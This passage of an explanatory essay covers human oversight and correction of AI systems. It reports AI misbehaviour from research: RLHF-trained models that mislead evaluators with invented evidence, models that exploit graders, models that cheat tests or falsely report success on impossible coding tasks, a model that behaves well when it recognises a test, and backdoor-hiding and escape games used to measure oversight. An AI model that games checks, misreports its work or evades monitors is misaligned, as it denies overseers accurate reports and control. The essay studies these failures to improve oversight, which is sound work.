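The advantage disappears if even the expert cannot recover from the system's mistakes, such as driving a car off a cliff, because u can then be as large as T.

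Both methods learn from the system's own mistakes, but a DAgger expert has to know what to do in every position, including ones she would never have got into. A passenger who can't drive may notice that the car is too close to the edge without knowing how far to turn the wheel. She could not supply the actions DAgger requires, but she could take part in coactive learning if she could suggest a slightly better path.

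### Learning from one mistake at a time

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) requires even less of the user. The system proposes a complete answer, and the user either accepts it or points out one mistake.

Suppose the answer is a list of ten repairs to a house in order of urgency. The owner can't write the list, but when she sees the squeaky door listed directly above the leaking roof, she knows they are in the wrong order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders. If the system chooses its proposals well, each complaint rules out at least half of the remaining orders, so it finds the right one after at most 21 complaints. In general, the number of complaints is at most log₂ N, where N is the number of possible answers.

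This works because each complaint brings the list closer to the right one. Formally, the suggested change must lie on a shortest route from the proposal to the target. Swapping two adjacent items that are in the wrong order always meets this condition. If users could ask to swap any two items, no distance measure would meet it. The dinner guests in the earlier puzzle were less helpful than the house owner, because an unhappy guest named three decisions without revealing which one to change.

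The user can also make mistakes, as long as she is right more than half the time. If she is right 90% of the time, the main term of the bound rises from about 22 complaints to 41, and at 60% it rises to 750. But the theorem assumes that she has this chance of being right in every round. If she doesn't know that the boiler is dangerous, she will accept a list with the boiler at the bottom no matter how often the system proposes it.

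### Removing the flaws that people notice

Hidden flaws are a problem for every method in this section, because a model cannot learn from a correction that nobody makes. As training removes the other flaws, the overseer catches a smaller share of those that remain, even if she is as careful as before.

Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts have one flaw each, and that the overseer would notice 15 of these flaws, a detection rate of 75%. Training on her corrections removes 12 of those 15. Eight drafts are still flawed, and she notices the flaws in 3 of them, so her detection rate has halved to 37.5%.

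The model has improved a great deal, but the finished work may not have. If she repairs every flaw she notices, 5 flawed drafts get past her both before and after training. Training spares her 12 repairs but doesn't make the finished work more reliable. The share of good drafts seems to her to have risen from 85% to 97%, but it has risen from 80% to 92%.

Her corrections also become less worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, the overseer repaired 87% of the flaws she noticed and broke 2.5% of the sound drafts. If she checked 1,000 drafts at those rates, she would fix about 130 and break 20 before the model was trained, but fix about 26 and break 23 afterward.

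So far, the hidden flaws have only stayed where they were. Training could also turn noticeable flaws into hidden ones. If 4 of the 12 flaws became harder to see instead of disappearing, the results would be as follows:

| In 100 drafts | Before training | 12 flaws disappear | 8 disappear and 4 become hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws she would notice | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden flaws | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
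| Flawed drafts that get past her | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the last column, the model produces fewer flawed drafts than before training, but nearly twice as many get past her.

How likely a model is to learn to hide flaws depends on the training method. Training it to imitate what the overseer wrote creates no particular tendency to hide them. Rewarding it for her approval does, because a draft with a hidden flaw earns as much reward as a correct one. The same is true if the reward depends on how little she edits, another option that Misra and colleagues analyse, because a draft she leaves alone counts as perfect.

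### Whether training on approval makes errors more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach behind the robot's backflip, to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

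For the questions, the reward came from a grader that imitated human judgements. One version used judgements of this task and another used general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
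|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific grader | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general grader | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, while the evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates did not fall simply because easy errors disappeared.

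The evaluators checked at least as carefully as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier programs usually failed the first one. In one case, the evaluator accepted the later program as correct although it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

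However, these numbers may be largely due to errors in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only whether this study showed it happening under ordinary training.

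The sizes of these effects are therefore unreliable. The fall in detection from 75% to 37.5% in the example above does not depend on them. It happens because training removes mostly the flaws that people notice, and it would happen even without any misleading behaviour.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is the most direct remedy, but it requires something like a full set of tests or an answer key. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

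Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to train a model on work that an expert can judge but lacks the time to judge often. A weaker model does most of the grading. At first, training raises both the grader's scores and the expert's, but the expert's scores later fall because the model being trained has learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Ye and Benton therefore collected new written feedback from the expert on the model's latest work, retrained the grader on it and continued training the model.

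They used this method to train one model to write short stories and another to plan research experiments. With a grader that they never updated, training achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on research plans. When they retrained the grader regularly, training achieved all of the possible improvement on both tasks. It also needed fewer expert judgements than training directly on the expert's scores: a third as many for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores, without the written feedback, were much easier to exploit.

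In both experiments, a stronger language model served as the expert, and its scores also defined success. The method can therefore correct a grader that no longer judges as well as the expert, but a flaw that the expert never notices would go unpenalized in both training and the final test.

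## How far correction reaches as AI becomes more capable

Correction should reach further than demonstration, mainly because a demonstration contains only what the person giving it can do, while a corrected draft also keeps the parts the overseer left alone, which may be far beyond her own ability. This advantage should grow as the drafts improve.

Suppose an overseer gets a task right 30% of the time when she does it herself. When she corrects drafts instead, she fixes 34.8% of the flawed ones and breaks 2.5% of the sound ones, as in the earlier break-even example.

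| Sound drafts before her review | Sound drafts after it | Her own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 30% |
| 80% | 85% | 30% |
| 98% | 96% | 30% |

The corrected drafts beat her own attempts in every row, and the lead grows from 36 points to 66, but only because the system improves. The gain from her corrections falls from 16 points to 5, and in the last row they make the work worse. Someone can therefore keep handing in excellent corrected work long after their corrections have stopped helping.

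The table depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that a system trained on her demonstrations never does better than she does, and that she corrects good drafts as skilfully as poor ones.

### Models that outplay the people they copy

A model that copies several experts exactly, giving each answer as often as they do, cannot beat the best of them, because its average score is the average of theirs. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple setting.

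A model trained to imitate people can outperform them by always giving their most common answer. Suppose many chess players face the same position, and each finds the good move 40% of the time, with the other choices spread across a dozen bad moves. A model that copies the players exactly also finds the good move 40% of the time, while a model that always plays their most common move finds it every time.

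The researchers trained models on Lichess chess games by players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they kept to the most likely moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

This works when different people make different mistakes. If 60% of the players fall for the same trap, the most common move is the one that falls into it, and the model plays that move every time. A flaw that everyone overlooks would likewise go uncorrected.

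### Strong students with weak teachers

A model can also surpass its teacher because it already knows more than she does. Language models learn much from text before anyone trains them for a particular task, so a teacher may only have to show what she wants. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human teacher.

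They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy that saw correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

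On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 was trained on answers from a teacher model roughly as capable as GPT-2. It typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. Student models outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, so a model trained to imitate a weaker one is not always limited to its teacher's level.

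The other two tasks were less encouraging. In chess puzzles, the teacher supplied a move, which is closer to a demonstration than a yes-or-no label is. Students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, and with any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. The last task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, most resembles an overseer's own work, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

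The students also picked up some of their teachers' errors. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. In theory, a student with unlimited data would copy its teacher perfectly and be no more accurate. The researchers reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But this reward can also lead a student to reject its teacher's correct answers.

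Human teachers may do worse than small models did, because language models are trained on so much human writing that they may easily imitate human errors. That writing also includes examples of people doing these tasks well, but it won't include such examples for tasks that nobody can do.

Later research found similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces them mainly to the weak teacher and to what the training rewards, and advises against training a student too long on weak labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when teacher and student are closer in size.

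In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of preference judgements and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code.

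When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which could easily be chance. The agents also had the advantage of submitting as many attempts as they liked and receiving a score for each, based on the correct answers. An overseer can't get such a score for work that nobody can check.

### Facts and wishes that only the overseer knows

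*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes a way to label examples without outside supervision. A model labels the examples itself, and a search procedure adjusts the labels until the model can predict each one from the others and no labels contradict each other. This method was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people. Giving the model people's labels as examples worked less well.

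The researchers designed one task to make the method fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

If such methods keep improving, developers may not need demonstrations or corrections for things that a model already understands. They will still need people to supply facts and wishes that the model cannot know. For example, Rebecca Green knew that she had never taken psychedelic mushrooms. She could have told her urologist in advance, but hardly anyone thinks to mention this until they read the opposite in a letter. Reading a draft can prompt people to supply knowledge that they would never have thought to put into an instruction or a demonstration.

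### Better drafts and rarer flaws

Drafts are improving quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. It also cites a 2026 estimate that the best model fails half the time on tasks that take people about five working hours. That task length had recently been doubling every four months. At that pace, it would pass a full working week within about a year.

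These figures count complete successes, so they show that flawed drafts are becoming rarer on a given task, but not that the remaining flawed drafts are closer to being correct. The best sign that they are closer is the eleven mathematics preprints whose main conclusions still held after the repairs.

When an AI's mistakes take less work to fix, an overseer who can do only part of the task can correct more of them. When mistakes become rarer, the people who use the work benefit, but the overseer becomes less useful, because people miss a larger share of rare mistakes and have more correct drafts that they might make worse. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on one of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics tests. An overseer with the skills assumed in the table above would have made those answers worse overall by reviewing them.

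But people also give stronger systems harder work, so flaws may not become rarer in practice. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of bad behaviour that seems to get worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that systems which match experts on standard tests still fail at some basic tasks, and that test results often overstate practical usefulness. An overseer therefore can't assume that a draft with the hard parts right also has the easy parts right. Her corrections can still help here, since she may be able to fix the easy parts herself.

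### Whether the remaining flaws are harder to see

Overseers and training both remove the flaws that people notice, so hidden flaws make up a growing share of those that remain. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may miss even when the fix is simple. In their example, an AI doing research builds a test for whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model may see the name and behave well because of it. Anyone could rename the file, but a reviewer who has never seen a colleague make this mistake might not think to check the name.

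Stronger systems may not always be better at hiding flaws, though. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models tried to hide malicious behaviour in programs that still passed their tests. Engels found that stronger models wrote more programs that worked as intended, but these working programs were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the model that inspected them.

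Developers can also train a system to produce work that people can easily check. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes such an experiment with school mathematics. The researchers trained one model to solve problems correctly and another to solve them incorrectly, and trained both to convince a small model that their solutions were right. The small model learned to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate as this training went on. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions.

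The drawback was that the model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suspects this was because the model had to reason in the same text that the small model checked, and that letting the model think first and then write a clear solution would help.

### More work than people can read

An overseer who can correct any single draft may still be unable to keep up with all of them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said each developer now submits at least 25% more changes than before they adopted AI tools, and 67% said the changes had become larger.

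CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The company benefits if managers believe that human reviewers can't cope, so the results need some support from other sources.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined code from open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

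Fewer comments per line could also mean the code has improved, or software now catches problems before a person sees them. The share of changes that somebody reviewed held steady at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use, but reviewers may be reading less closely.

The LeadDev survey supports this. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understood what a change was meant to do but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. In addition, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

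Overseers who could not have written the code are probably affected most by this, since reviewers already take longer to review unfamiliar files. They can have an AI system do some of the reading, but 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood the task when it wrote the code may well misunderstand it again when it reviews the code.

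### Less practice for the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony" of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their understanding of what is happening, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Colonoscopy offers some direct evidence, because doctors do it both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics began using it for other patients. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of these examinations afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months may explain part of the decline.

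Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. According to *Comprehension Audits*, those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and did not save a significant amount of time on average. Because the developers were learning something new, the result is better evidence about how future overseers will acquire skills than about how experienced ones lose them.

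Someone who has never been able to program has no programming skill to lose, but she still needs some skill in reading and debugging code to check the work. She can also lose the habit of checking. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, the overseer's inattention affects what the agent learns.

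Reviewers can stay in practice, for example by looking for planted flaws and getting prompt feedback, and accountability may also help. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully.

### Overseers and systems as opponents

Engels tries to put numbers on what happens as the gap between overseer and system widens. The paper treats oversight as a game between a *Guard*, who plays the overseer, and a *Houdini*, who tries to escape oversight. Language models play both roles. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

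1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings at that game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating at a game may not match its general ability, which Engels measures by how often people prefer its answers to those of other chatbots. The paper assumes that as general ability increases, the rating stays flat until the model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. If the overseer's line is steeper than the opponent's, oversight gets easier as both improve.

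The table shows the estimated success rates when the system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

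The result for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. These figures also account for help from a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps, each with a 70% chance of success, works only 49% of the time.

The trends as models become more capable are more hopeful than the current results. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models made better overseers but not noticeably better opponents. In Mafia, both improved, but overseers improved faster. Opponents gained more than overseers only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked.

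These numbers are hard to apply to people. The opponents were models following instructions to misbehave, the games were simple, and Engels describes many of the backdoors as obvious to humans. None of the games required the overseer to repair a piece of work. A Guard in Backdoor Code also lacks options that other overseers may have, such as running tests, demanding a simpler draft, or removing a suspicious part without proving that it is malicious.

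### What researchers expect

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, is optimistic about oversight that relies on judging work, because he thinks evaluation is easier than generation. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the examples of sports fans who can tell who is winning and shoppers who can choose a phone they could never build. He accepts some exceptions, such as in cryptography, but thinks the principle holds for academic research, including research on AI safety.

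He pictures tasks in levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks alone. They can evaluate level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. For example, one model might write a large program while another points out bugs that a person can confirm. Assistants trained on level-two tasks then help with level three, and so on. In his 2024 talk, demonstrations are the lowest rung of a ladder, followed by evaluation and then assisted evaluation.

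Leike says the main difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. A system might also recognise that a task is beyond its supervisors and take advantage. The early evidence was thin. In one experiment at OpenAI, people judged programs slightly better with a model's critiques than without, but Leike called the result inconclusive because the difference could have been noise. He thinks people only need to extend oversight far enough to trust an AI system that does research slightly better than they do, which could then work on the rest of the problem.

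Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked at OpenAI, agrees that evaluation is easier but thinks this solves only part of the problem. In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, he says that he needs months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. He expects teams of experts to catch a lot of misbehaviour by systems somewhat smarter than they are. But he points out that GPT-2, or even GPT-3, could not have reliably caught a malicious GPT-4.

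A couple of hours may be enough to recognise a bad paper, but fields have built on convincing papers for years before anyone found they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about such errors. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, which have no clear test of success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but make systematic errors on others, such as how far we can use an experiment on one model to judge whether another is safe.

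Bowkis and colleagues argue that people may combine drafts badly even if every draft is correct. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be close to 10%. An overseer could check each study carefully and find nothing to correct, because the mistake is treating the studies as independent evidence.

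Science usually recovers from such mistakes when later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research on very capable systems may not be able to recover this way, because a wrong conclusion could lead developers to release a dangerous system. They think this could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

*Comprehension Audits* argues that the volume of AI work could overwhelm people long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Under its proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the developer would have to pause any release that depended on the research until somebody could explain it. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, but if only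 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

No AI company has tried this yet, and the standard may be so strict that it rules out some good oversight. For example, people confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having to understand it. But most AI research has no formal statement for software to check it against. For that research, the proposal would at least reveal whether anyone understands what they have approved.

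These positions overlap, but each makes a prediction that at least one of the others disputes:

| Position | Prediction | Who disputes it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | With better assistants, people can judge work further and further beyond their own ability | Bowkis and colleagues: on fuzzy tasks, even the smaller pieces may need judgement that people lack |
| Aschenbrenner | Experts can catch much of the misbehaviour of systems somewhat smarter than they are | *Comprehension Audits*: they will run out of time well before that |
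| Bowkis and colleagues | AI safety research that has passed human review may contain more errors than research by people | Leike: such research is easier to evaluate than to produce |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Oversight can fail while experts could still understand every piece of work | Leike: AI assistants can do much of the evaluation for them |

Giving reviewers more time would help to show who is right. Slower reviews should catch most of the errors that hurried ones miss if volume is the main problem, but extra time will make little difference if people's judgement is at fault. The experiment with the holiday program offers a hint, although its task was far simpler than safety research. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code had a vulnerability and let them look again. Many of those who had missed it then found it, but 60 of the 146 participants never did.
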